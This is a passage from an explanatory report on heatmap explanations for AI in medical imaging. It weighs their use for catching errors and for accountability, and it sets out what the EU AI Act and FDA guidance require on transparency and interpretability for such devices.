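Supporters of explanations reply that doctors need them to catch errors. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* that explanations let physicians check predictions against medical knowledge and notice when a model relies on artefacts or the peculiarities of one hospital. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, accuracy figures show how often a model is right but not why. A model that is right for the wrong reasons may fail on patients who differ only slightly from those in its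 training data.

Testing at other hospitals would catch many such failures, but it can miss a shortcut that also works there. The reply is therefore convincing for audits, where DeGrave and colleagues' heatmaps suggested specific cues to test. It is much less convincing for a doctor assessing a single patient, since heatmaps did little to protect clinicians from biased models in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment.

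The other main reply concerns accountability. Borra and colleagues write that clinicians can't justify or contest a recommendation they don't understand. Radiologists remain professionally responsible for their judgements, though legal liability may also fall on hospitals and manufacturers. But a heatmap helps with accountability only if it is faithful. If an unfaithful map highlights a lesion, the radiologist may record the lesion as the basis for the system's output when the system used something else. A log of the software version, its output and its tested error rate would be more dependable for investigating a mistake.

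Some critics of heatmaps want models that are interpretable by design, such as Attri-Net, instead of explanations added afterwards. Developers can also show how likely each answer is to be right. These estimates are well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers marked "80% certain" are correct. They are more directly useful for a doctor's decision than a heatmap is, but they can become unreliable when the mix of patients or the scanners change, so they need validation too.

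Many researchers provide a heatmap without strong validation. Fahad and colleagues had high overall concern about 18 of the 24 studies they reviewed, often because nobody had tested the system at another hospital. One brain tumour classifier provided three kinds of explanation and reached 99.83% accuracy, but on a public dataset that may not represent real patients. Researchers also seldom check the explanations themselves. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cites a review of 490 radiology studies published between 2016 and early 2021. Of these, 179 used explanation methods, and only one formally measured how good its explanations were.

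### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024 and places the strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, most medical devices that use AI count as high-risk because they need certification from an independent body. Some low-risk devices that manufacturers can certify themselves may not.

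Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires manufacturers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's performance and limitations and, "where applicable", any features that help explain its output. Under Article 14, the system must be designed so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output correctly, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice) and override it. The article lists interpretation tools as an example of what may help them interpret the output.

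Neither article requires an attribution map or any other technique. A manufacturer could probably comply by providing a clearly explained probability and good instructions. A misleading heatmap could even count against the manufacturer, since the aim is for users to interpret the output correctly. The requirements could become more specific once the overdue technical standards on how to comply are published.

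The delay is one reason lawmakers postponed the duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the start date for AI in medical devices to 2 August 2028. As of December 2026, Articles 13 and 14 do not yet require manufacturers to make these devices interpretable, although the EU's separate law on medical devices already applies.

Many devices will avoid the new duties for longer, because a manufacturer that has sold at least one unit of a model before the start date can keep selling that model without complying until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, which could affect some public hospitals. The European Commission must also specify by August 2027 where existing product law already gives equal protection, and it may limit provisions including Articles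 13 and 14 on those grounds. Taylor Wessing says a proposal from December 2025 would apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent.

Hospitals that use AI must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, though they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Training on what a heatmap can and can't show would fit this duty well.

Patients have no general right to an explanation of how imaging software reached its answer. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, the AI Act's right to an explanation of an individual decision does not cover medical devices. The transparency rules in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, cover only certain kinds of automated decision and don't entitle every patient to a technical explanation, although researchers, including Gambetti and colleagues, often cite the law as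 a reason for explainable AI.

### What the US regulator asks for

By June 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized about 1,450 devices that use AI, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most reached the market by a route that requires the manufacturer to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale in its intended use, technological characteristics and performance testing.

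US law gives explanations the most weight for software that does not analyse medical images. The 21st Century Cures Act exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that the FDA's January 2026 guidance on such software puts more emphasis on transparency as a protection against automation bias. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for the exemption, so adding a heatmap would not free its manufacturer from FDA oversight.

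In June 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators jointly published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of principles that are not legally binding. The document defines a device's "logic" as information about how the device reached a result, and "explainability" as the degree to which someone can explain that logic in a way a person can understand. The principles describe sharing the logic as valuable "when this information is available and easily understood". They also recommend telling users about known biases, the ways a device can fail, and patient groups that were rare in the training data.

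In draft guidance from January 2025, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces, the FDA lists heatmaps among the displays that users may be able to turn on or off. It asks manufacturers to describe such options and how they might affect users' decisions, and to explain in the labelling any visualization that adds context to the model's output. The FDA therefore doesn't ask for a heatmap, but under this draft a manufacturer that includes one should explain what it means. The FDA asks for much more detail on accuracy, including confidence intervals and results for different groups of patients, which is close to what Ghassemi and colleagues recommend.

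A random forest's importance map could go in the same documentation to describe what the model uses across all patients. A significance map would fit better with the description of the training data. With either map, the manufacturer should state that it does not explain any one person's diagnosis.
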